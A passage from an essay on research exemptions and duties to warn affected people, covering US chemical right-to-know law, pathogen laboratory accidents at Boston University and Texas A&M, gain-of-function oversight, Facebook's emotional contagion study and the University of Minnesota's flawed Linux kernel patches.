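Environmental review also applied only because a federal agency had approved the experiment. Sirica found that NIH had no regulatory authority over releases it did not fund, so he could not stop it from reviewing them. Advanced Genetic Sciences, the company that sponsored Lindow's research, asked NIH to approve trials of the same organism on other plants. It then obtained a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides. The foundation sued again, but the U.S. District Court for the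 District of Columbia upheld the permit under pesticide law in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). By then federal agencies had divided responsibility for biotechnology. The legal writer Fogelman noted that the Department of Agriculture required the procedures of the 1969 Act but EPA did not. The public's right to an environmental assessment could therefore depend on which agency handled the application.

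### What employers must tell laboratory staff

Workers who handle chemicals have firmer rights to information than neighbours do. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its Hazard Communication Standard in 1983. The standard first covered manufacturing, and OSHA extended it to other industries in 1987. Employers must keep a list of the hazardous chemicals on site, label the containers and train workers before they first use the chemicals. They must also give workers access to safety data sheets, which describe each chemical's dangers and how to handle it.

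Laboratories have lighter duties under this standard. They must keep the labels on incoming containers, keep the data sheets that arrive with shipments, and train their workers, but unlike factories, they do not have to write a full hazard communication programme.

In 1990 OSHA added a standard for laboratories that requires employers to write a chemical hygiene plan setting out safe procedures and protective equipment. Employers must tell workers where to find the plan, which exposure limits apply, and what symptoms overexposure causes. They must also provide training, which covers how to detect a release, when a worker is first assigned to the laboratory and again before new kinds of exposure. After a spill, leak or explosion that probably exposed someone, the employer must offer a medical consultation.

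A research laboratory may also create a substance that nobody has studied. If the substance is a by-product of unknown composition, the employer must assume it is hazardous. This rule is sensible because it protects workers before anybody has proved harm.

Both standards protect only employees. Neighbours and students who are not on the payroll have no rights under them, although a university may choose to give students the same training as staff. Federal OSHA rules also do not cover state universities directly, so their employees' protection depends on whether the state runs its own approved programme.

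### What the 1986 Act gives neighbours

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people, many of them in the crowded districts nearby. The US Congress responded by passing the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act as part of the Superfund Amendments and Reauthorization Act of 1986.

Under the Act's planning rules, EPA lists "extremely hazardous substances", the chemicals most likely to kill or seriously injure people after one short exposure in an accident. For each it sets a threshold planning quantity, between one pound and 10,000 pounds, based on how toxic the chemical is and how easily it gets into the air. A site that holds at least this much must notify a state commission and a local emergency planning committee within 60 days. It must also name a coordinator, report relevant changes within 30 days, and promptly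 answer the local committee's requests for information needed for its emergency plan. EPA's *Emergency Planning and Notification* (2020) sets out these duties.

Local committees must include elected officials, police, firefighters, hospitals, the media, community groups and site owners, according to EPA's *EPCRA Frequent Questions*. These committees can plan an evacuation without every resident having to understand the chemistry.

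If a large enough quantity escapes within 24 hours, the site must immediately telephone the state commission and the local committee's emergency coordinator. The caller must give whatever is known of the following, without delaying the call to find out more:

- the chemical and an estimate of how much escaped
- when the release happened, how long it lasted, and whether it went into air, water or land
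- the health risks and any medical care that exposed people need
- precautions, including evacuation

A written follow-up must come as soon as practicable. This notice is not required if the release exposes only people on the site, so workers in that case depend on OSHA's rules.

Sites with larger stocks of hazardous chemicals must also submit safety data sheets and annual inventories. Anyone may ask to see the chemical data and the emergency plans, according to the *How to Comply Manual* (2018) from a state emergency response commission (SERC). A separate public register, the Toxic Release Inventory, lists the locations of facilities that make or use certain toxic chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Role in Emergency Planning and Notification at Chemical Facilities* (2017).

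Residents mostly have a right to look up information. The emergency call goes to officials, who must then warn the public. This is probably the right order for a gas release, because a fire service can reach a neighbourhood faster than a laboratory can. The arrangement works badly if the committee is inactive or the laboratory's chemicals are missing from the inventory.

### A university laboratory with 600 pounds of acrolein

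The Act's research exemption removes from the definition of a "hazardous chemical" any substance "to the extent it is used in a research laboratory" under the direct supervision of a technically qualified individual. The exemption is limited because only some of the Act's duties depend on that definition.

Suppose a university laboratory uses 600 pounds of acrolein, a toxic liquid, in its experiments. Acrolein has a planning threshold of 500 pounds, and a release of one pound is large enough to report, according to J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 355* (2022), a reprint of the federal list. EPA's guidance applies to this laboratory as follows.

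| Duty under the 1986 Act | Does it apply to the acrolein? |
|---|---|
| Notify the state and local planning bodies, name a coordinator and answer the local committee's questions | Yes |
| Telephone officials at once if a pound or more escapes in 24 hours and exposes people off site | Yes, unless the whole site has no hazardous chemicals outside exempt laboratory use |
| Submit a safety data sheet and include the acrolein in the annual inventory | No |

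The planning duty still applies because Congress tied it to the list of extremely hazardous substances, not to the definition that contains the exemption. EPA explains this in *Does the research laboratory exemption under Section 304 apply to Section 302?*, which also covers releases. A site must make the emergency call if it produces, uses or stores any hazardous chemical, even if the chemical that escapes is exempt. A campus with a large tank of heating fuel would probably meet that test. EPA's *What facilities are exempt from Section 304 notification requirements?* concludes that nearly all sites, and perhaps all, will have some hazardous chemicals.

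The exemption removes the inventory duty even though acrolein is an extremely hazardous substance. EPA's *Applicability of EPCRA 311 Exemptions To Extremely Hazardous Substances* treats such substances as a subset of hazardous chemicals, so the exemption covers them. Syracuse University, in *Tier II Reporting* (2018), tells staff to leave substances used in research laboratories out of the annual report.

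Neighbours lose more from this than the table suggests. In its initial planning notice, the university has to state only that the site is covered, not which chemical is there or how much. The inventory would normally supply those details. Without it, the local committee has to ask the university, which must then answer. An active committee can therefore get most of what firefighters need, but a resident who looks up the university's inventory will not find the acrolein and may wrongly conclude there is none.

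The exemption depends on how a chemical is used, not on the building it is in. EPA's *Exemption for research laboratories and medical facilities under 311 and 312* covers quality-control laboratories inside factories but not full-scale pilot plants or laboratories that produce speciality chemicals. By that reasoning, drums in a campus warehouse should be counted in the inventory until a laboratory starts using them.

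The exemption makes a difference only when a laboratory has a large stock or an especially dangerous chemical, which are the cases neighbours have most reason to know about. The reporting thresholds already exclude small amounts. Most hazardous chemicals enter the inventory only above 10,000 pounds, and extremely hazardous ones at 500 pounds or the planning threshold, whichever is lower. This weakens the argument that laboratories need the exemption because they use many chemicals in small amounts and change them often, which would make an annual list tedious to compile and quickly out of date. Expert supervision may make an accident less likely, but it doesn't help people outside the building respond to one.

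### An exemption that depends on warning staff

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 strikes a better balance. EPA's *Toxic Substances; Revisions of Premanufacture Notification Regulations* explains that companies must normally notify the agency at least 90 days before they make or import a new chemical. Requiring this for every experimental compound would badly slow chemical research, so the law exempts small quantities made solely for research and development.

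Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024), a company qualifies only if a technically qualified person uses the substance or directly supervises its use. The company must also notify its own research staff, and any researchers it supplies directly, of health risks that may be associated with the substance. To decide whether a warning is needed, it must review the information it has on possible risks. EPA puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the exemption.

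The company is thus excused from notifying the regulator only if it warns the people who handle the chemical. The right-to-know Act instead exempts a laboratory that has qualified supervision, without requiring it to warn anybody. OSHA's rules may require a warning to the same workers, but a laboratory that breaks them keeps its exemption.

The conditions on the 1976 Act's research exemption have gaps. A company can skip the risk review if the work stays in laboratories that handle every substance of unknown toxicity with suitable care. Non-commercial university research does not have to meet the conditions at all, because it has a separate exclusion under the adjoining rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). The exemption also does not require a warning to neighbours, who may breathe the chemical if it escapes.

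A later rule under the same Act leaves local notice optional, even for some outdoor tests. Researchers who release certain listed microbes must first send EPA a signed certificate with the test's location, expected duration and planned start date. According to J. J. Keller's *Activities conducted outside a structure*, they must attach evidence of any notice they have given to state or local authorities, but the condition does not require them to give it. EPA already receives the date and place, so sending a copy to the local health department would take almost no extra work.

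A research exemption could drop the paperwork meant for commercial products but keep the warnings to staff and emergency planners. Drafters of AI laws faced the same choice. The two American chemical statutes together contain most of the provisions such an exemption would need, but neither combines them.

### Europe's rule for modified micro-organisms

The European Community came closer in April 1990 with Directive 90/219/EEC, on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms. "Contained use" meant work in which physical barriers, sometimes combined with chemical or biological ones, limited the organisms' contact with people and the environment. Member states had to apply the directive to companies and universities, whether or not they received public research money.

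The directive regulated research more lightly but did not exempt it. It separated small-scale teaching, research and development from industrial operations, and lower-risk organisms from the rest. Operators had to notify a national authority before using an installation for the first time. After that, those doing small-scale research with lower-risk organisms only had to keep records that the authority could ask to see, while those working with other organisms had to notify it again.

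Where necessary, the authority had to ensure that there was an emergency plan for the area outside the installation before an operation began. People whom an accident could affect had to be told about the safety measures and what to do in an accident, without having to ask. This information also had to be public and kept up to date. After an accident, the operator had to inform the authority immediately and report what had escaped, how much, and how it had responded. The member state then had to alert any other member state that the accident could affect.

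This addressed the main weakness of the American rules, which left neighbours to find out about a laboratory themselves and then ask for its minutes or chemical inventory. But it did not entitle them to hear about each experiment, and the words "where necessary" let national authorities decide which laboratories were dangerous enough that people nearby had to be told.

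## Pathogen laboratories and dual-use research, 2001 to 2026

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Congress responded in June 2002 with a law that greatly increased what pathogen laboratories had to report to the federal government and restricted what the government could disclose to anyone else. The law treated information about dangerous laboratories mainly as something a terrorist could use, whereas Europe's 1990 directive had treated it as something neighbours might need.

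### What laboratories must report, and what the government withholds

The health secretary keeps a list of "select agents", organisms and toxins that could severely threaten public health. As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* lists 36, including Ebola virus, smallpox, the plague bacterium and ricin, plus eight that the health and agriculture departments regulate jointly, such as anthrax and Nipah virus. A laboratory must register before working with any of them. The rules have no general exemption for research, but they exempt diagnostic laboratories under certain conditions. The secretary can also exclude strains too weak to pose a severe threat.

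The select agent list determines which laboratories have to report mishaps. McCook noted in *Congress admits biosafety gaps* that, in 2007, laboratories working with the SARS virus had no such duty because the virus was not on the list. It has since been added.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release* sets these deadlines:

- A laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must immediately tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department's inspection service, as well as the police or another law enforcement agency. This applies even if the material turns up again.
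- A laboratory that discovers a release must immediately tell one of the same two federal agencies if the release exposed a worker or got past the primary containment barriers.
- In either case, a completed form must follow within seven days.

The report of a release must state how much escaped, where it went, what hazards it poses and how many people "at the entity" it may have exposed. The regulation doesn't require an estimate of how many people outside the entity may have been exposed.

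Staff get the most information. Laboratories must train them before they enter an area where colleagues handle select agents, keep an emergency plan where staff can read it, and give them a hotline for anonymous complaints. Laboratories must also coordinate the plan with local emergency services, but they have no duty to inform neighbours directly. If the health secretary finds that an escape threatens public health, the secretary must alert state and local health authorities and, "if necessary", the public.

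The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* forbids federal agencies to release the following under the Freedom of Information Act:

- registration and transfer records that show which laboratory has which agent, or where a laboratory is
- the security measures at a particular site
- any notification of a release, theft or loss
- parts of inspection reports that identify a laboratory or its agents, if the agency decides that publication would endanger public health or safety

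The blanket ban on disclosing release notifications is hard to defend. A report that a worker breathed in bacteria last spring is of little use to a thief, yet agencies must keep it secret automatically, while they decide case by case whether to disclose an inspection report. Congress can still ask for the information, agencies can publish statistics, and the ban does not bind the laboratories themselves or state and city governments.

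### The tularemia infections at Boston University

In 2004 researchers at Boston University were developing a vaccine against tularemia, a bacterial disease that does not spread from person to person but can kill 30 to 60 percent of untreated patients when it infects the lungs. The researchers used a weakened strain that had never been linked to human illness and was not a select agent, so they worked at the second of four biosafety levels. But a vial that arrived from the University of Nebraska on 15 April also contained the virulent form, which was a select agent.

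Two researchers fell ill in late May and a third in late September. They went to three different clinics, where no doctor recognised tularemia, and all three recovered after taking antibiotics. *Report of Pneumonic Tularemia in Three Boston University Researchers* (Barry, 2005) gives these details from the city's investigation. Investigators never established how the virulent strain got into the vial. Barry later gave a newspaper one hypothesis, that the Nebraska laboratory had used blood from an infected rabbit.

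An internal inquiry at Boston University found that Peter Rice, the senior scientist, "had reason to suspect" by September that his staff had been exposed, according to the Boston Globe's *Probe cites lag before BU lab work was halted* (2005). Tests on 28 October showed that the material was contaminated. Fox News' *Boston Univ Confirms Lab Workers Fell Ill* reported that the university told the state on 9 November and the city on 10 November. State law required reports of both suspected and confirmed cases. The university's newspaper, B.U. Bridge (2005), wrote that officials notified the health departments "upon learning of the workers' exposure", but did not mention the twelve days between the test results and the report to the state, or Rice's earlier reason for suspicion.

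Barry concluded that proper health monitoring would probably have revealed the cluster earlier and might have prevented the third infection. Two unexplained cases of pneumonia in one small team should have prompted a warning to the rest of it, regardless of how the vial was labelled.

The university kept the strains it knew to be virulent in a locked freezer under video surveillance, required two signatures on receipt, and had not yet opened them. Meanwhile, staff were handling the contaminated strain in a laboratory where only 8 of the 25 researchers who counted bacterial colonies always did so inside a safety cabinet. The university did not routinely check that an organism was the one it had ordered. The federal duty to report begins on discovery, so it may never arise for a laboratory that does not check its stocks.

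The public learned of the tularemia infections on 18 January 2005, ten weeks after the city did. An e-mail to all medical campus staff followed a day later, although investigators had already interviewed people on the affected floor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0* attributes the silence to the fact that tularemia does not pass between people. That was a good reason not to issue an emergency warning, but residents should still have been told, because they were judging the university's safety record at the time. The university was seeking approval for a laboratory at the highest biosafety level, to study diseases such as Ebola, in a neighbourhood where more than 25,000 people lived within a mile.

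The city did not let tularemia research resume until the university had retrained staff and rewritten its procedures. Rice lost his post as chief of infectious disease research, and federal workplace inspectors opened an investigation. The city also promised mandatory rules for reporting infections among laboratory workers. The following year, *Disease surveillance in Boston biological research laboratories* (Barry, Gunn and Pendarvis, 2006) described new regulations on monitoring workers' health.

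### What the courts required for Boston's neighbours

Residents challenged the planned high-containment laboratory in state and federal courts. In *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the state's environmental secretary had no rational basis for approving the university's environmental impact report. The report's worst case was a release of anthrax, which does not normally spread between people. The report had not analysed the escape of a contagious pathogen, or whether a site in a less populated area would reduce the harm.

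NIH, which was helping to pay for the building, had to assess the risk under federal environmental law. In November 2007 a National Academies panel found NIH's draft assessment neither sound nor credible. NIH started again, and in 2012 it published a study comparing the risks from 13 pathogens at the Boston site with those at a suburban and a rural site. A federal judge accepted this assessment in 2013, and research at the highest containment level began in 2018.

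The rulings gave neighbours a right to a public analysis that properly examined the worst plausible accident. They did not entitle anyone to be told about a particular experiment or infection, so they would not have required disclosure in 2004. The delay led to a much better assessment, but most of the building was already standing by the time residents could read it.

### The unreported infection at Texas A&M

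On 9 February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella* bacteria into an aerosol. *Brucella*, then a select agent, causes a long feverish illness that can damage the heart or nervous system. The researcher was experienced with tuberculosis but had no training in *Brucella*, which can enter through the eyes. She wore loose glasses that were adequate for tuberculosis, and investigators concluded that she was infected through her eyes while cleaning the aerosol chamber. This failure to warn staff before a test preceded any failure to report.

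CDC inspectors visited thirteen days after a university researcher was exposed to *Brucella* during an experiment, and they did not notice the exposure. Nobody knew about it at that point, although some news reports implied that the university had hidden it from the inspectors. The researcher fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and her doctor first diagnosed flu. She then remembered the *Brucella* work and told her doctors, and the state laboratory confirmed the infection on 16 April. GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, testimony to Congress in October 2007, cites CDC's view that she might have become much sicker if she had not made the connection herself.

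She told the university authorities, who were then required to tell CDC immediately but did not do so for a year. In November 2006, GAO investigators studying high-containment laboratories asked the officials who knew about the case whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent, and the officials did not mention her.

CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) reports that the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, found out through Texas freedom-of-information requests, which the federal secrecy rules do not block. Texas A&M finally notified CDC in April 2007. On 20 April CDC stopped all *Brucella* work in the laboratory concerned and all aerosol work with select agents at the university. On 30 June it extended the order to all select agent work there, the first time it had suspended an entire institution.

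By then the Sunshine Project had also discovered that blood tests in April 2006 had suggested that three other workers had been exposed to *Coxiella burnetii*, which causes Q fever. The university said it had believed that only confirmed illnesses were reportable, and suggested that some of the workers might have been exposed elsewhere. CDC disagreed that an illness had to be confirmed, because waiting for symptoms could endanger the worker and, with a contagious disease, other people. There was some uncertainty about what a raised antibody level proves, but the university's reading could not excuse its failure to report the *Brucella* case, where it had a sick worker and a laboratory diagnosis.

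An 18-person CDC team found missing vials, experiments without federal approval and at least seven cases of unauthorised access to select agents at Texas A&M, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). In February 2008 the university announced that it would pay $1 million. According to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*, earlier penalties had mostly been between $12,000 and $50,000, and Texas A&M had first proposed $10,000. The university's new president said she had offered the larger sum to get research restarted sooner. The health department's inspector general recorded the settlement in *Select Agents and Toxins* (2008), which notes that universities and companies settling such cases contest the allegations and deny liability.

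The suspension probably hurt the university more than the fine, since it had an $18 million federal biodefence grant. Both penalties came only because an outside group stepped in. *Brucella* is no longer on the health department's list or the joint list, so a laboratory might not have to report a similar infection under these rules today.

### Whether secrecy makes laboratories safer

The security argument for secrecy is strongest for inventories. A public register showing which building and freezer hold plague bacteria would help a thief choose a target, and details of alarms and guard shifts would help even more. Officials have also applied the argument to security weaknesses. In October 2008 GAO reported, without naming them, that two laboratories at the highest biosafety level had poor security. *Pathogen labs lack security*, in The Scientist, noted that the Associated Press had identified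 both, in San Antonio and Atlanta. Withholding the names until the laboratories had fixed the problem was sensible, but it worked badly because so few such laboratories existed.

Neighbours need to know whether an accident exposed anyone outside the laboratory, what symptoms to look for and whom to call. They rarely need the information that a thief would want. A local hospital needs to know which diseases to test for when a laboratory worker arrives with a fever, and the laboratory can tell it in confidence. Secrecy also does little against insiders, who have no use for a public register. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory, though he died before any trial and some scientists dispute the conclusion.

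Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how many accidents go unreported. In 2007 the Associated Press counted more than 100 accidents and missing shipments at American laboratories since 2003, and found that some laboratories had not reported accidents as the law required, according to Claims Journal's *Congressional Report Questions Germ Labs’ Security* (2007). The Dallas Morning News found that CDC had learned of only 15 exposures since 2006, although about 350 facilities were authorised to use select agents. The two counts cover different events and periods, so the difference between them does not show how many accidents went unreported. A low count could mean that laboratories were careful or that they did not report their accidents. GAO's Sushil Sharma told Congress that CDC's inspectors depended on documents and on people reporting honestly, according to CIDRAP News' *House committee airs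 safety concerns about biodefense labs*.

Laboratories also have reasons unrelated to terrorism for keeping accidents quiet. GAO listed bad publicity, the risk of losing grants, and the widespread belief that an infected worker is almost always to blame. These reasons suggest a better objection to publishing accident reports, that publicity might lead laboratories to report even fewer accidents. GAO pointed to aviation, where investigators analyse mistakes without attributing them to individuals, and said experts thought some anonymity would encourage reporting. A public summary could name the organism, the kind of accident and the outcome, and leave out the worker's name and the storage arrangements. Serious penalties for hiding an accident would still be necessary, because an institution would have a reputation to protect even if the worker were anonymous.

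### Experiments that need permission

The reporting rules above are written for work that will go ahead. Oversight of dual-use research, whose results could be used for good or harm, also covers whether anyone should do an experiment and whether a journal should publish it. The select agent rules include a limited form of this oversight. For example, a laboratory needs the health secretary's approval before it gives a select agent certain kinds of drug resistance or combines the virus behind COVID-19 with genes that make the original SARS virus dangerous.

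The wider debate began in 2011 with H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Fouchier introduced mutations into the virus and passed it repeatedly from ferret to ferret, since ferrets catch and spread flu much as people do. Kawaoka put a mutated H5 gene into the 2009 pandemic flu virus. Both produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages.

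The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advised NIH, saw the manuscripts only after the experiments were finished. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods or the exact mutations. Supporters of withholding these details argued that others could use them to copy the viruses, while supporters of publication argued that health officials could use them to watch for the same mutations in wild birds and poultry, and that nobody had a workable system for sending them only to those who needed them. In March 2012 the board read revised versions and backed full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his paper to the journal.

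By then the options were poor, because the viruses already existed, several hundred people had heard Fouchier describe his work at a conference, and withholding a paper could not reduce the risk of an accident. Four US policies were meant to move the decision earlier.

| Policy | Research it covered | Who had to be told |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 federal policy | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 dangerous agents and toxins | Funding agencies reviewed their own projects and reported to the President's homeland security adviser |
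| 2014 policy for institutions | The same experiments and agents | Researchers told a review committee at their institution, which told the funder within 30 days of its review |
| 2017 health department framework | Proposals expected to create, transfer or use enhanced versions of potential pandemic pathogens | The funding agency sent the proposal to a departmental review group before paying for it |
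| 2024 policy, due to take effect in May 2025 | A longer list of agents, and pathogens made more capable of causing a pandemic | Researchers told their institution, which told the funder; the riskiest proposals also needed departmental review |

In 2014, CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox were found on the NIH campus. That October, the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted its framework.

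Under all four policies, information went to a committee, a funder or the White House, but none of them required notice to the people living near a laboratory. The public also learned little about decisions made under the 2017 framework. The department approved the resumption of work in Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories without announcing it, and the public found out from a journalist at *Science* in February 2019. The department kept confidential the names and reasoning of the reviewers who had judged the pandemic risk. A funder may need to protect an unpublished idea for a while, but that doesn't explain keeping the reviewers' names secret.

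### Boston University's chimeric coronavirus, 2022

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University's high-containment laboratory posted a paper about a hybrid coronavirus. They had put the Omicron variant's spike protein on an early strain of the COVID-19 virus to find out whether the spike explained why Omicron caused milder disease. They tested the viruses in a type of mouse unusually vulnerable to COVID-19. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice it infected, the early strain killed all of them, and Omicron killed none.

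Officials at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH whose grants the paper acknowledged, said the university should have told them before doing the work. The university replied that it had no such duty because it had paid for the experiments itself and had used the federal grants only to develop tools and techniques that the laboratory shared. It also said that because the hybrid was less deadly than the early strain, the work was not gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities.

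The department's framework favoured the university, because it concerned research that the department was considering for funding. But money for shared tools supports the experiments that use them, and a funder cannot do its required screening of dangerous work if a laboratory alone decides which costs count. The comparison with the early strain was also selective, since the hybrid was far deadlier to mice than Omicron. The select agent rules didn't settle the matter, because they restrict mixtures with the original SARS virus, and both parts of this hybrid came from the COVID-19 virus.

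A duty to notify should not depend on whether the researcher thinks an experiment is dangerous, because that is the question a reviewer is meant to decide. The university could easily have described the plan to its funder and said that it thought no review was necessary.

The city was told about the contentious experiment before the federal funder knew of it. The university said that its biosafety committee, which includes local residents, and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the work. Eighteen years earlier, in 2004, the commission had learned of the tularemia infections after the university and the state.

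### The 2025 order and the publication of records

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. It directed agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend such research elsewhere until a new policy was in place. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

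The order also called for more disclosure than any of the earlier policies. Institutions that receive federal money would have to report dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work as far as the law allowed. The government would then publish information about the projects, subject to limits for national security and intellectual property. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Under a rule like this, Boston University could not have avoided reporting its experiments on the grounds that it had paid for them itself, although it could still have argued that they were not dangerous.

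Residents could use a public register of projects to learn what kind of research a local laboratory does, but the register would not necessarily list accidents. They could learn about some accidents from biosafety committee minutes, which NIH has required institutions to post since 2025. In 2007 the Sunshine Project read such minutes and found nine other accidents at American laboratories, four of which had exposed workers. But an accident will only appear in the minutes if somebody records it. At Texas A&M, according to the Sunshine Project's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again*, the biosafety officer's main response to the Q fever results was to tell the committee's co-chairs, one of whom was the professor responsible for the researcher who had caught *Brucella*.

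## Online experiments run without telling the people affected, 2012 to 2025

Members of a website usually have no sign that a test is under way, whereas people who live near a pathogen laboratory can at least see the building. A researcher can also reach hundreds of thousands of members. Three online experiments led to public disputes. Facebook altered what users saw to study their moods, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent flawed code to the Linux kernel, and researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with members of a Reddit forum. Ordinary research ethics rules protect the people under study but not bystanders. Most of the people affected by these experiments were under study, so the rules might have been expected to protect them.

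### Facebook's News Feed

Facebook's News Feed shows each user a selection of friends' posts. From 11 to 18 January 2012, the company altered that selection for 689,003 users to test whether emotions spread between people who do not meet. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

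Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. One group of users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being omitted from the feed, depending on the user's ID. Each group had a control group whose feeds lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

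Users who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, a drop of 0.1 percentage points, and more negative words, a rise of 0.04 points. Users who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction by similar amounts. Kramer and colleagues argued that such small effects still mattered, because on Facebook's scale even the smallest would have altered hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The same reasoning applies to possible harm, because a tiny average change can include a few people who were already depressed and became noticeably worse. The study did not look for such people.

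The paper described users' acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy, which they agree to when they join, as informed consent. But accepting a general policy does not tell users the purpose or risks of a particular experiment, or give them a chance to refuse it.

The users fitted the Common Rule's definition of human subjects, since the researchers changed their surroundings and recorded how they reacted. The rule did not bind Facebook, a private company, but it could have applied through Cornell University, where Jeffrey Hancock was a professor and Jamie Guillory a graduate student. According to Cornell's statement, reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, its review board saw no need for a review because Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen only results, not data. The statement described the Cornell researchers' part as limited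 to initial discussions, analysing the results and helping to write the paper. But the paper credits all three authors with designing the research. If that is right, Hancock's lack of access to the data was a poor reason to skip the review, because the possible harm came from the design.

Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, recalled that the authors had cited Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset", according to Retraction Watch, a site that covers problems in published research. A board that reviews only the data from an experiment cannot protect the people in it, because the experiment is already over.

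The public learned of the experiment when the paper appeared in June 2014, almost two and a half years after it ended. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies two main complaints: users had consented only to the standard terms of service, and nobody outside the project had meaningfully reviewed its ethics. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, PNAS's editor-in-chief, Verma, acknowledged that Facebook's practices might not have fully met the principles of informed consent and a chance to opt out, but defended publication because the Common Rule had not applied to the company. A chemical laboratory can avoid a disclosure rule because its work is research, but Facebook avoided the research rules by having run the experiment for "internal purposes".

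### The Menlo Report and the conditions for deception

In August 2012, a few months after Facebook's experiment, a group of computer scientists, lawyers and research-ethics specialists completed *The Menlo Report* with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. It adapts the principles of medical research ethics to research on computers and networks. Its main change is to base ethical review on whether research could harm people, including bystanders, rather than on whether it has human subjects.

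*The Menlo Report* gives the example of a researcher who runs live malicious software to watch how criminals control it. The software could escape and infect strangers' computers despite several layers of protection. The report recommends that the researcher weigh that risk beforehand and prepare a list of parties to notify if it happens. If reaching every victim is impracticable, it may be feasible to tell service providers or others who can limit the damage. The Common Rule does not require notifying bystanders of such incidents.

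It also advises researchers to respect contracts and acceptable-use policies, and says that consent to one research purpose does not cover another. By that standard, Facebook's policy was too general to count as consent.

Research ethics does permit deception. Researchers may give subjects a misleading consent form, or study them without their knowledge, if a review board agrees to alter or waive informed consent. *The Menlo Report* lists the four conditions that the Common Rule then set for this, all of which a study had to meet:

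- The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
- The waiver will not adversely affect their rights and welfare.
- The research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.
- Whenever appropriate, the subjects receive further information after taking part.

The last condition is the basis for debriefing, in which researchers tell subjects afterwards what happened and why. A board may also require researchers to let subjects have their data destroyed. It can also waive debriefing, for instance if learning that researchers had tricked them with a fake phishing e-mail would hurt people more than the e-mail itself did. Researchers who study criminals often ask for this waiver.

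A board might well have approved the Facebook study on these terms, since the expected effects were small. It would probably have required a debriefing, and Facebook could have delivered one through the same News Feed.

*The Menlo Report* was only guidance and recommended no means of enforcement. EPIC (2012), a privacy organisation, urged the department to follow federal privacy law instead of adopting unenforceable principles. The objection was fair, but privacy law would not have covered every harm that the principles did.

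### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on much of the world's computing equipment. Programmers propose changes, called patches, and maintainers decide which to accept. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get security flaws past the maintainers by hiding them in patches that looked helpful. They called these patches "hypocrite commits". Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports that the researchers sent five patches from two accounts with invented identities.

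The university's review board apparently decided that this was not human experimentation, according to *How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021), a post on a discussion site. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) criticises security researchers and a review board for failing to see that an experiment on live projects was connected to human-subjects research. That description fits this case.

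The Common Rule's definition of a human subject gives some support to the board's apparent reasoning, because the Minnesota researchers could say they were studying how the project reviews code, not the people who review it. But the test deceived particular maintainers to see whether they would notice the flaw, so it is more natural to call them subjects. Linux users were bystanders whose computers could have been exposed to attack if a flaw had got through. Because the board asked only whether the study had human subjects, neither group was protected.

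The dispute became public after a doctoral candidate at the University of Minnesota submitted a small patch on 6 April 2021 (Prakash, 2021, *Here's Why University of Minnesota is Getting Banned*). Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected another trick and banned contributions from the whole university. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board soon concluded that the recent patches appeared to have been sent in good faith, so the earlier deception had made maintainers distrust work that was probably honest.

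It also created a lot of extra work. The university had submitted nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*, and developers had to re-examine the accepted contributions from the paper's authors. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that they found none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel.

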